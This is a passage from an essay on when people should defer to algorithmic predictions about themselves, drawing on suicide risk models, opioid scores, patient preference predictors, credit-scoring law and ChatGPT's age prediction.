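The age check shows a weakness in this argument. Taking every holder's word would give the right answer for 95 percent of the accounts, and following the model would give it for 95.7 percent. Because the model has the better record, under preemption the company would have to believe that all 830 flagged holders are minors. If only 1 percent of holders were minors, taking their word would be right 99 percent of the time and following the model 95.9 percent, so the company would have to ignore the model. But a flag would still raise the chance that a holder is a minor from 1 percent to 19 percent, which is enough to justify a check. In both cases, following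 only the source with the better record wastes information. A defender of preemption could reply that the company should defer to the Bayesian calculation, but that calculation is a way of using the total evidence.

The case for preemption is stronger when people weigh evidence badly. Suppose a patient has an implanted device that predicts epileptic seizures accurately, and she feels fine when it warns her. Feeling fine may be almost worthless as evidence about whether a seizure is coming, so on the total evidence view, she should give it almost no weight. But she may give it as much weight as the warning, and if she does, she would do better to follow the device and ignore how she feels.

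Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption are more serious for AI than for human experts. An accurate system can seem infallible, so people may assume that it has already accounted for whatever they know. Marta might suppose that a model with two years of her messages must have accounted for the frightened relative. Human experts can usually give reasons, while many AI systems give only a conclusion, so someone who gives up her own reasons is left with none. AI systems can also influence what people see and read, which makes it harder for them to notice when a system they trust is misleading them.

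Lange proposes that users defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or revisit that deference when the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, though in practice it resembles preemption with a list of exceptions. The last exception covers the broken leg but seems too generous, because almost everyone who disputes a prediction about herself knows something the system didn't account for. The research on clinicians suggests a stricter condition, that the new reason must make the system's prediction more likely wrong than right. This stricter rule may seldom be needed for now, since Lange thinks few current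 AI systems will easily meet the requirements for deference.

Philosophers also disagree about whether accuracy is enough to make an AI system an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, even when their predictions are highly accurate, because expertise requires a relation with understanding. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and experts against a different critic. They say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is an expert.

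In ordinary cases, accuracy matters more than understanding. If a dog reliably warns its owner before a seizure, the owner should sit down when warned, even though the dog understands nothing about epilepsy. Understanding matters more in unusual cases, because someone who knows why a rule works has a better chance of noticing when it won't. A doctor can see that a broken leg changes the professor's plan to go to the movies, even if the doctor has never met another moviegoer with a broken leg.

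### Evidence about people like you

A person might reject this approach because the figures describe a group and she is an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport made this objection in the 1940s. He argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Allport thought the outcome depended on the causes in that delinquent's own life.

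Meehl replied to this kind of argument with the example of Russian roulette. In his example, you have to play, but only once, and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and one with five. You will either live or die, but the frequencies still give you an excellent reason to choose the revolver with one bullet.

The objection is stronger in law. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) describes a concert where 99 percent of the audience got in without buying a ticket. If a court convicted you on that figure alone, it would be punishing you for what other people did, and whether you had bought a ticket would make no difference. People also have less reason to obey the law if they expect punishment either way.

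In Geddes's other example, a ride-sharing car injures a pedestrian. The evidence against Uber might be a witness who is 80 percent reliable, or the fact that 80 percent of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. Geddes says that both make it equally probable that Uber is to blame, but that people will see the witness as more legitimate evidence. If courts relied on market share, Uber would end up paying for accidents its competitors caused, and they would have little incentive to improve their safety.

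The usual reply, argued at length by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, is that all evidence relies on generalizations. We believe the witness because people who see a car in such conditions are usually right about it, and we believe Marta because people in her position usually know how they feel and tell the truth about it. What we should conclude from the witness's report even depends on Uber's market share. If 80 percent of the cars are Ubers and a witness who is 80 percent reliable says that the car was *not* an Uber, then by Bayes' rule there is still a 50 percent chance that it was.

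The two kinds of evidence still differ. If the car had been a Lyft, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same. Predictions differ in the same way. A rating based only on Marta's age and postal code would be the same whether or not she was anxious. A rating that uses her messages may depend on what she is like, and an examiner can test whether it does by running the model without the messages.

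Market share is still evidence and should affect an observer's confidence. The argument about incentives gives courts a reason not to punish people on statistics alone, but it doesn't show that the statistics are wrong, or that someone at the concert is more likely to have bought a ticket than they imply.

The philosopher Jorgensen argues that the right to be "treated as an individual" allows the police to use statistical predictions but limits what they can base them on. People must be able to anticipate which variables will count and avoid them by their own choices, so characteristics that nobody chooses should not count as evidence of lawbreaking. The first parole prediction tool fails this standard because, as Geddes notes, one of its 21 factors was the nationality or race of the prisoner's father. So a variable can be a poor basis for punishing someone even if it makes a prediction more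 accurate.

*Listening to algorithms* draws a parallel between criminal verdicts and verdicts about a person's own mind. The reply that all evidence generalizes is weaker against this parallel. While Marta is still deciding whether to trust her mother, the number of similar people who distrust their mothers is not a reason for or against trusting her.

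## Clinical risk scores and the patient's word

Doctors and nurses often have both a patient's statement and a computed score. Whether the statement or the score deserves more belief depends on what the developers evaluated the model against, how soon anyone can find out which was right, and what the clinic does with the result.

### Denials of suicidal thoughts

Hospital staff ask psychiatric patients whether they are thinking about suicide, and some who say no die by suicide soon afterward. *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) reviewed the records of 76 patients who took their own lives in the hospital or just after leaving it. Fifty of the records included the patient's last answer about suicidal thoughts, and 78 percent of those patients had denied having any. Twenty-one of the 76 had promised staff not to harm themselves.

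The study had no comparison group, so these figures can't show that a denial is worthless. Most patients who deny suicidal thoughts survive, and a study of deaths leaves them out. The same problem affects severe anxiety or agitation, which Busch and colleagues thought was a more useful warning sign. It was present in 79 percent of the patients during their last week of life, but many psychiatric patients who survive have it too.

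*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that also included people who did not die by suicide, and treated a patient's statement as a test for later suicide. Of the people who later died by suicide, 41 percent had expressed suicidal thoughts (the test's sensitivity), and 86 percent of everyone else had not (its specificity). Among people who had expressed such thoughts, 1.7 percent died by suicide over an average of nine years, though the results varied widely between studies.

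A denial is therefore weak evidence against a later suicide. It multiplies the odds by about 0.7 (59 percent divided by 86 percent), so a patient who says no is at somewhat lower risk than one nobody has asked.

A patient can also deny suicidal thoughts truthfully and still die by suicide. Busch and colleagues noticed that most patients' symptoms rose and fell during their last week, often after a short improvement. A patient may have no thoughts of suicide on Monday morning and be in crisis by Tuesday night. Her denial on Monday described her state of mind at the time, which she had strong authority to report, so her death the next day wouldn't show that it was false.

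Other denials come from the wording of the question. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* describes a survey of 1,570 people, most of whom had been suicidal at some point. When asked whether they had ever "seriously thought about killing yourself," 332 said no. About one in seven of those 332 later reported having thought "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should kill myself," possibly because they did not consider those thoughts serious. Other patients hide what they are thinking so that they can go home.

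### What suicide models add

Most suicide prediction models use medical records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of such models, covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the models classified as high risk 45 percent of the patients who died by suicide (sensitivity) and classified as low risk 95 percent of those who did not (specificity). If 0.7 percent of all patients die by suicide within a year, 6 percent of those classified as high risk would do so (positive predictive value).

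Among 10,000 such patients, a model with this accuracy would flag about 530, of whom about 32 would die. It would miss another 38 deaths. For self-harm that leads to hospital treatment, sensitivity was about the same and the positive predictive value was 17 percent.

The reported sensitivity for self-harm was 82 percent in studies that compared selected patients who had harmed themselves with selected patients who had not, but 46 percent in studies of whole groups. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

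| Evidence | Sensitivity for suicide | Specificity | A positive result multiplies the odds by | A negative result multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient expresses suicidal thoughts (McHugh and colleagues) | 41% | 86% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Model flags the patient (Spittal and colleagues) | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 0.6 |

The comparison is rough because the two rows come from different patients and different follow-up periods. A high-risk flag seems to be a much stronger warning than a patient's report of suicidal thoughts, but a low-risk result is hardly more reassuring than a patient denying them. Similarly, *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events* reports a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, for a model based on patients' past mental health care. An earlier study reported 0.59 for a standard set of screening questions.

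Suppose a model flags a patient and she then denies having suicidal thoughts. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, her denial would lower her estimated risk from about 6 percent to about 4 percent. The real change is probably smaller, because her records may already mention what she told doctors before. Her denial may not contradict the prediction at all. She will most likely live, but she can have no suicidal thoughts today and still be at several times the average risk.

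A more powerful model would face the same difficulty. When only 0.7 percent of patients die, a flag has to multiply the odds of death by about 140 to be right half the time. About 16 percent of people treated in a hospital for self-harm return within a year after harming themselves again, and a flag that multiplied those odds by 10 would be right about two times in three. But as Spittal and colleagues point out, clinicians most need to know about the next few days or weeks, when far fewer people will have harmed themselves again.

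### The dispute over guidance

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, says in *Self-harm* (2022) that professionals should not use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. They should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe. Spittal and colleagues agree, and recommend that everyone treated for self-harm get an assessment of their needs, treatment for risks that can be changed, and follow-up care.

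Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that this advice rested on very little evidence. The review that NICE commissioned included only two studies, both about how well different professionals judged risk, and the committee relied mainly on its own experience. Fazel has helped develop prediction tools of this kind, so he has a stake in the question, but the criticism of the review is easy to check and seems fair. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), a larger review led by Seyedsalehi, identified five models that performed well on new patients and many others that nobody had tested properly.

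The committee's main worry was that clinics would use low scores to turn people away. Seyedsalehi and Fazel reply that clinicians already turn people away without tools, and that nobody has tested whether tools make this more common. Of the people who had been in contact with mental health services in the week before they died by suicide, services had classed 80 percent as low risk, according to national inquiry figures quoted by the University of Nottingham.

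Patients' own predictions also deserve more attention than they usually get. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk* summarizes a study of people who had harmed themselves, in which most scales predicted repeat self-harm no better than the patients' own ratings of their risk, and some did considerably worse. A clinic that uses such a scale could learn about as much by asking patients how likely they think they are to harm themselves again.

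Much of the disagreement about suicide models depends on what happens after a model flags a patient. The *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* of one American model describes the usual procedure in three health systems, where staff may stop asking once a patient denies suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. If a flag prompts a nurse to sit down with that patient and ask again, a false alarm takes half an hour of their time. If a flag were enough to detain her, the hospital would confine about sixteen people who were not going to die for each one who was. If the clinic reserved its help for flagged patients, it would miss more than half of the deaths.

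A flag is therefore a good reason to inquire further after a patient's denial, but not to call her a liar or detain her. We don't yet know whether even this modest use saves lives, though we may find out from trials like the American one.

### Opioid scores

Doctors in the United States use a different kind of score when deciding whether to prescribe opioids. States keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. A commercial program called NarxCare turns these records into scores from 000 to 999 for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and adds a separate score for overdose risk. The narcotics score rises with the number of doctors and pharmacies the patient has used, the doses, and how much the prescriptions overlap.

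Someone collecting pills from several doctors will score high on these measures, but so may someone with a complicated illness who sees several specialists. The company that owns NarxCare doesn't disclose how it weights its data, so neither the doctor nor the patient can work out why a particular score is high.

In July 2020 a patient called Kathryn was in a hospital with severe pain from endometriosis. The staff stopped her opioids and discharged her while she was still unwell. One of them told her she was probably unaware of "how high some risk scores are" in her chart. Kathryn said she had never misused drugs. The journalist Maia Szalavitz, who reported the case in Wired, wrote that a likely explanation was that a veterinarian had prescribed controlled drugs for Kathryn's dogs and a database listed them under her name.

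If that is what happened, Kathryn had the kind of private information that should override a prediction. It explained the score, anyone could check it with a phone call, and it would have applied to few other patients in the data. But she could offer it only if somebody told her what the score was based on.

In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi (2023) argues that the score left Kathryn in pain and also wronged her as a source of knowledge. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "testimonial injustice" means giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. An X-ray can support a patient's report of a broken bone, but a doctor treating chronic pain may have little besides the patient's word and must look for signs of whether to trust it. Fricker calls these signs markers of trustworthiness.

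Pozzi claims that the score has become one of these markers, and a bad one. In one study, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying records, except for acute conditions they could verify. Yet the score is based on correlations in a population, which may not apply to the individual patient. Pozzi also lists criminal history as a possible input. Because police in the United States watch racial minorities more closely, a score that used criminal history would lower the credibility of people whom doctors already tend to disbelieve. Pozzi cites research showing that clinicians often underestimate women's pain and undertreat Black patients because of false beliefs about how much pain they can bear.

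Prejudiced doctors did all this before risk scores existed. Pozzi answers that a colleague can notice and correct one doctor's prejudice, whereas a score affects the patient at every hospital and pharmacy that consults it. Doctors also have a reason to go along with the score, since the authorities can act against those who prescribe too much.

Pozzi accepts that a doctor may disbelieve a patient for a valid reason, so the argument depends on whether the score is one. Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, insists that this requires evidence and complains that people who write about medical AI tend to presume prejudice. A doctor may trust a computer too much without being prejudiced against anyone. And if a score predicted addiction much better than patients and doctors could, giving it more weight than the patient's word would be a response to the evidence.

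Hummel also doubts that finding an injustice ends the discussion. Justice toward speakers is one value among several, so a hospital might in principle accept some injustice in exchange for much better care. Anyone defending an opioid score on these grounds would have to show that care improves that much, by comparing overdoses and untreated pain with and without the score.

There is some evidence against NarxCare's accuracy. Hummel describes a 2021 study by Cochran and colleagues, who compared one of NarxCare's risk measures with a World Health Organization questionnaire on drug use. The patients whom the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain, so its mistakes tended to involve the people with the strongest medical reasons for taking opioids. Hummel concludes that patients do suffer an injustice here.

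That conclusion goes a little further than Hummel's own test allows. The study shows that flagged patients often deserve more belief than the score suggests, but not that anyone disbelieved them out of prejudice. The conclusion would follow if an institution can commit the injustice through its procedures, as Pozzi holds. Whichever definition is right, Kathryn's doctors made a serious mistake because they relied on an unexplained number to decide something they could have asked her about.

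The questionnaire in the Cochran study also relies on what patients say about their own drug use, though they have less reason to lie to a researcher than to someone who can prescribe. A doctor can reasonably give a denial of misuse less weight when the patient is asking for opioids. The denial is still evidence, though, and the obvious next step is to go through the prescriptions with the patient one at a time. NarxCare's scores are supposed to start that kind of conversation. Patients may also have legal rights to challenge a score, though these rights vary from place to place.

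### A model that supported patients

Pain is the clearest case of first-person authority, yet doctors often want visible evidence before they will act on a patient's report of it. For knee arthritis, that evidence is usually an X-ray, which a radiologist grades for severity on a standard scale. Black patients in the United States report more pain on average than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might have a cause outside the knee, such as stress, or the grading might miss a cause inside it.

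Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested the second possibility with data from a large American study of knee arthritis. They trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain score from the X-ray, whereas most medical image models learn to copy the radiologist's grade. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43 percent.

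The network used only the X-rays, so if it could predict more of the difference than the grades did, the X-rays must have contained relevant information that the grades left out. The patients had been reporting something real about their knees that the standard scale, which researchers developed in the 1950s from white British patients, had partly missed. Doctors use the grade to help decide which patients to offer a knee replacement.

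*Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare* (Hardalupas 2024) discusses a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its builders had trained it to predict each patient's future cost of care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the model underestimated their needs. At the same score, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

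Hardalupas also observes that writers on medical AI worry about software overruling doctors but rarely consider that it may conflict with what patients know. Pierson's study is a useful exception, but it took only a number from each patient, so someone whose knee hurts mainly on stairs or at night had no way to say so. Hardalupas fears that systems like these entrench one way of describing an illness and make it harder for patients to offer another.

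Image models can often identify a patient's race from an X-ray, even when radiologists cannot, so a network might account for part of the gap by detecting which patients are Black. Checking whether its predictions also track pain among patients of the same race would help rule this out. More than half of the gap remained unexplained, as did most of the variation in pain between individuals.

For that reason, it would be a mistake to use the network to judge whether patients are telling the truth about their pain. If it predicts mild pain from an X-ray and the patient reports severe pain, her report should stand, because the network was trained on other patients' reports and many causes of pain don't appear on an X-ray. A high prediction gives a doubtful doctor a reason to look at the knee again, but a low one is almost no reason to doubt the patient.

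### Patients who cannot decide

Sometimes a prediction has no current statement to contradict, because the patient is unconscious or too confused to understand a decision about her treatment. Doctors in many countries then ask relatives what she would have chosen, but relatives are often wrong. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, and their chosen representatives or relatives tried to guess their answers. The guesses were right 68 percent of the time, and were not noticeably more accurate when the two had discussed the matter beforehand.

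Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would use surveys and facts such as a patient's age, sex and religion to estimate what she would want. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing, such as emails and messages, and on any records of her earlier treatment decisions. Doctors could ask the model what she would choose.

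Earp and colleagues argued that this was technically feasible, but they had not shown that it predicted patients' choices better than relatives do. Digital twins have captured little of what distinguishes one person from another, which is a reason for caution. A personalized model is needed only for patients whose treatment choices would differ from most people's. A fair test would compare the model's predictions with relatives' predictions for those patients, and would also check how often patients change their own answers.

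One of several objections based on autonomy is that choosing for oneself means acting on one's own reasons, so even a correct prediction of a patient's choice doesn't count as her choosing. That is true, but it applies equally to a daughter's guess about what the patient would choose. Once the patient can't choose, someone else must, and knowing what she would have wanted helps them choose well.

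The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has compared using the original predictor to convicting someone on statistics alone. If a hospital withdraws treatment because 70 percent of women of the patient's age and religion would want that, it is treating her according to other people's wishes. The personalized version partly answers this objection, because its prediction depends on what she wrote. But a language model also fills gaps with what it has learned about people in general, and a doctor reading its output couldn't easily tell which parts came from her.

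The philosopher Jakob Mainz has examined another objection, that a patient may care about how the decision is made as well as what it is. She might want her husband to decide even if a computer would predict her wishes better, because she trusts him or because he will have to live with the result. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer by making predictions more accurate.

A patient's right to decide includes the right to say who will decide later, so a hospital should ask patients while they are well whether they would want a predictor used, and for what.

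### When a prediction contradicts a directive

Some patients have left written instructions. Suppose a man signed a statement five years ago refusing a ventilator, even if his life was at risk. He is now unconscious with pneumonia, and a model trained on his messages estimates an 80 percent chance that he would accept a ventilator.

Under England's Mental Capacity Act, a refusal like his binds doctors if it is valid and covers the situation. He exercised his right to refuse when he signed it, and a prediction that he would decide differently now does not count as withdrawing it.

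The model's evidence could still matter if it dates from after he signed the refusal. A prediction based on earlier messages adds nothing, because he knew his own history and refused anyway. But suppose that last year he spent a week on a ventilator, and afterward wrote to a friend that he was glad of it and would do it again. The Act allows for people who have since acted in a way clearly inconsistent with their refusal, and for circumstances they didn't foresee. The model would have been useful for finding the message, but the doctors should rely on the message itself, which his family and a court can read and argue about.

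Many directives are vague or don't cover the decision at hand, and predictions have more of a role in those cases. A patient who refused "aggressive treatment" may not have said whether that includes antibiotics, and a model given her letters might help her family work out what she meant.

If a patient's capacity to make decisions comes and goes, it is often best to wait. Someone who is delirious on Tuesday may be able to answer for herself on Thursday, and her answer then should count for more than any prediction. If waiting is dangerous and doctors rely on a model instead, its training data matters. A woman with bipolar disorder may write hundreds of messages a day when she is manic and very few when she is well. A model trained on all of them would mostly predict what she wants when manic, and when she was well she may have asked her doctors to disregard those wishes.

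### Implants that predict seizures

Some people with epilepsy have tried an implant that monitors their brain activity and warns them when a seizure is likely. These patients can speak for themselves, and they decide whether to take medication, sit down or cancel a drive after a warning. Any disagreement is therefore between the device's prediction and the patient's own judgment.

Some users paid too little attention to the warnings. One told researchers, "I just ignore it anyway." Early predictions had been wrong or had missed seizures, and users who lost trust stopped giving the device feedback, which made its later predictions worse. Other users came to trust it completely and felt almost merged with it. Such trust can be dangerous too, because a person who treats the lack of a warning as proof of safety may swim alone despite feeling a seizure coming on.

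Seizure predictions can be checked within hours, unlike predictions about suicidal thoughts or pain. A patient can record each warning from the device, each time she feels a seizure coming, and each seizure. After a few months, she will know how far to trust the device and her own sense that a seizure is coming.

Acting on the warnings makes this record less reliable, however. If she takes medication and no seizure follows, she can't tell whether the warning was false or the medication worked. It is therefore better for the device to record its predictions at first without warning her, so that she and her doctors can check them against her actual seizures before she starts to rely on them.

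Similar devices for depression would be harder to check. Imagine one detects the onset of a depressive episode and recommends medication to a woman whose mother died last week. The device may have correctly detected a change in her brain, and she may be right that she is grieving and that grief is appropriate. More brain data wouldn't settle whether she should take the drug, because that depends partly on how she wants to grieve.

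## Credit scores, age checks and the right to contest

A loan applicant can't ignore her credit score the way a patient can ignore a seizure implant's warnings, because the lender decides whether she gets the money. If she thinks the score is wrong about her, she has to persuade someone else, and she may not know who that is.

Disputes like this depend heavily on who has the burden of proof, since that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The prosecution has the burden in a criminal trial, but Marta has it when she asks for a loan, because a lender that is unsure can refuse. Institutions also choose what proof they will accept, so Marta could be right about herself and still lose because she has no payslip or passport to show.

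### Why lenders prefer records to promises

A lender can believe that Marta intends to repay and still doubt that she will. Nearly every applicant promises to repay, including those who later default, so the promise barely helps a lender predict who will repay.

Oded Netzer, Alain Lemaire and Michal Herzenstein (2019), in *When Words Sweat*, analyzed the text of loan requests on Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. Borrowers who promised to pay, or who mentioned God or a hospital, defaulted more often than borrowers who wrote about things like their after-tax income. The promises presumably didn't cause the defaults; people in difficulty may just feel more need to reassure a lender.

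A record of payments is harder to fake, because building one takes years of paying bills. It reflects her ability to pay as well as her honesty. But it covers only the past. If Marta starts a better-paid job next month, she knows something that her record doesn't show, and a lender may accept her employment contract as proof. She could also pledge her car or find a guarantor. The lender then has less need to believe her, because it can recover some of the money if she doesn't repay. Neither option helps someone who owns nothing and has no relative with money.

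Some people have little payment history, so lenders have looked for other behavior to judge them by. Tobias Berg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. They used ten facts the website collected automatically, including the customer's type of device, the time of day and whether she mistyped her email address. These facts scored 0.696 at predicting who wouldn't pay, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A credit bureau's score reached 0.683 and the two combined reached 0.736, so each contained information that the other lacked.

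Even so, a prediction that a particular customer won't pay would usually be wrong. About 0.9 percent of the purchases ended in default. Among customers who mistyped their email address the figure was about 5 percent, which means that 19 out of 20 of them paid. A shop could still reasonably refuse to give these customers credit. It loses money on a group of customers when:

chance of default > profit on a paid order ÷ (profit on a paid order + loss on an unpaid order)

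If the shop earns €2 on a paid order and loses €60 on an unpaid one, the threshold is about 3 percent. It would then be sensible for the shop to refuse the whole group, even though it should believe that each member would probably pay.

Someone who is refused credit has no chance to prove the score wrong by repaying, so nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. A bad score can also help cause the default it predicts, because a higher interest rate may make repayment harder.

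### When answers count as behavior

Some lenders give applicants a psychometric test, with questions about their attitudes, habits and reasoning. Although the test looks like a self-report, the lender doesn't have to believe the answers. The test's developers give the questions to many borrowers, wait to see who repays, and score each answer by how often the people who chose it repaid. Meehl set out the principle in 1945, arguing that a psychologist can treat an answer on a personality questionnaire as verbal behavior and study what it correlates with, without assuming that it is true.

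Irani Arráiz, Miriam Bruhn and Rodolfo Stucchi (2017), in *Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Credit Information*, evaluated a test of this kind at a bank in Peru. They found that it could help the bank lend to more small-business owners who had no credit history without making its loans riskier overall. For owners with a credit history, it could serve as a second check to screen out some of the riskier ones.

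Such tests let people without records offer some evidence about themselves, but applicants can't tell how their answers will be interpreted. Marta might truthfully answer that she often lends money to friends, and lose points because earlier borrowers who gave that answer defaulted more often. Insisting that her answer was true wouldn't help, because the lender never questioned it. The scoring also depends on new applicants answering as earlier ones did. If people learn which answers earn a loan, reliable and unreliable applicants will give the same ones, and the test will do little to help the lender tell them apart.

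### Disputing a fact and disputing an inference

A customer of the German shop might complain that she never mistyped her address, or she might admit the error but deny that it has anything to do with whether she pays her bills. The law generally gives people much more help with correcting an error in the record than with contesting a conclusion drawn from it.

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act's section *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* lets a consumer dispute the "completeness or accuracy of any item of information" in her credit bureau file. The bureau must then investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and delete anything it can't verify. The burden of proof is on the bureau, so if Marta's file wrongly lists a missed payment, she doesn't have to prove that she paid on time, although a receipt would help.

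Suppose instead that every entry in the file is accurate, and Marta objects only to the lender's conclusion that she is a bad risk. A lender's own estimate isn't an item in the bureau's file, so this procedure doesn't require the lender to defend it.

Under Regulation B, a set of rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that turns down an applicant must give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. But the CFPB's official interpretation doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. If the lender turned her down because of the age of her car, for example, it must name that as a reason, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

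In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. A later circular (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders who tick the nearest reason on a sample form when it doesn't describe what their model used. The agency withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with a circular on how bureaus should investigate disputes (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation still requires specific reasons, so a lender that gives vague ones because of the withdrawal takes a legal risk.

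A rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 made a larger difference. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it removed every reference in Regulation B to disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, written by consumer lawyers, lists three major changes, none of them to the notice of reasons.

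Disparate impact was one of the few legal grounds for challenging an inference rather than a fact. If considering applicants' email providers had led a lender to reject far more women than men, applicants could have argued that the lender should justify the practice or stop it, even though every email address was correct. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the law.

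### The European rulings

European law does more to let people question a score. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a lender a poor score for an applicant known as OQ, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA told OQ the score but kept secret the weights used to calculate it. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts these decisions. Where it allows them because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. Without the ruling, OQ would have faced a lender that couldn't explain the score and a bureau that could but denied having decided anything.

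In February 2025, the court ruled on how much such a person can find out. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used CK's data. A formula alone would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

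An explanation like this can reveal a wrong entry and show someone what to change before applying again. It is less useful for judging whether the rule is good. An applicant might learn that a higher income would have raised her score without learning whether people on her present income usually pay their phone bills.

The GDPR also gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, but that right is hard to apply to a prediction. If a bureau estimates Marta's risk of default at 20 percent and she repays in full, the estimate wasn't necessarily inaccurate, since four out of five people with that estimate would be expected to repay. Checking its accuracy requires repayment records for a large number of borrowers with the same estimate, which the bureau has and Marta doesn't.

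### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data people provide. The right they propose would cover "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputation, and which are hard to verify but still affect important decisions.

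Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and why it is relevant and acceptable for the decision. The company would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they thought was unreasonable.

The requirement to justify the method in advance moves part of the burden of proof to the company. That seems fair, because a company with a hundred thousand repayment records can test its model and one applicant can't. The requirement would probably also keep companies from using some models that nobody had tested properly.

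It is harder to say which data are acceptable. The German shop could show that typing errors predict default, but that doesn't settle whether it should deny someone credit because of one. Under Jorgensen's standard for policing, the answer would depend on whether customers could have anticipated that typing would count and chosen to type more carefully, and they could not have anticipated it. If the shop announced it, customers would check their spelling and the variable would lose much of its predictive value, as Berg and colleagues recognized. So a lender may be able to use a fact like this only as long as its customers don't know that it counts, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the practice.

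Justifying a method in advance also doesn't help someone whose case is unusual. A model may be reliable for borrowers in general but lack data on Marta's new job, so the chance to challenge the result afterward is more useful to her. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from November 20, 2026, gives applicants a similar chance when a lender assesses them automatically. They can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review by a person, though the lender can still refuse the loan.

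### ChatGPT's age prediction

Age should be easier to prove because it is a fact with a clear criterion. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the restrictions meant for minors.

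OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the system may consider the general topics a person discusses and can override the date of birth they gave at sign-up. A prediction can also change, so an account may switch to the version for minors after months on the adult one. Since August 2026, the version for minors has been ChatGPT for Teens, which limits content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also describes study tools and extra controls for parents.

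An adult whose account switches can keep using it with the restrictions, or prove her age through a company called Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. Once she verifies her age, OpenAI stops making predictions about her account.

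Unless Persona also checks a document, the selfie provides another model's estimate of her age rather than proof, based on her face instead of her habits. The second estimate is still useful because it uses different evidence and is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the first. If a thirty-year-old woman asks for help with algebra at midnight, a model may classify her as a teenager based on her account activity, but not based on her face. A nineteen-year-old who looks younger will probably need the document.

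Some adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors object more to having to prove their age than to the mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from paying subscribers who found themselves in the restricted version, including one who said they would rather delete their account than send a selfie. Their objection is reasonable, because they have to give up some privacy to correct the company's error. But OpenAI can't take their word for it, since a fifteen-year-old would also claim to be an adult.

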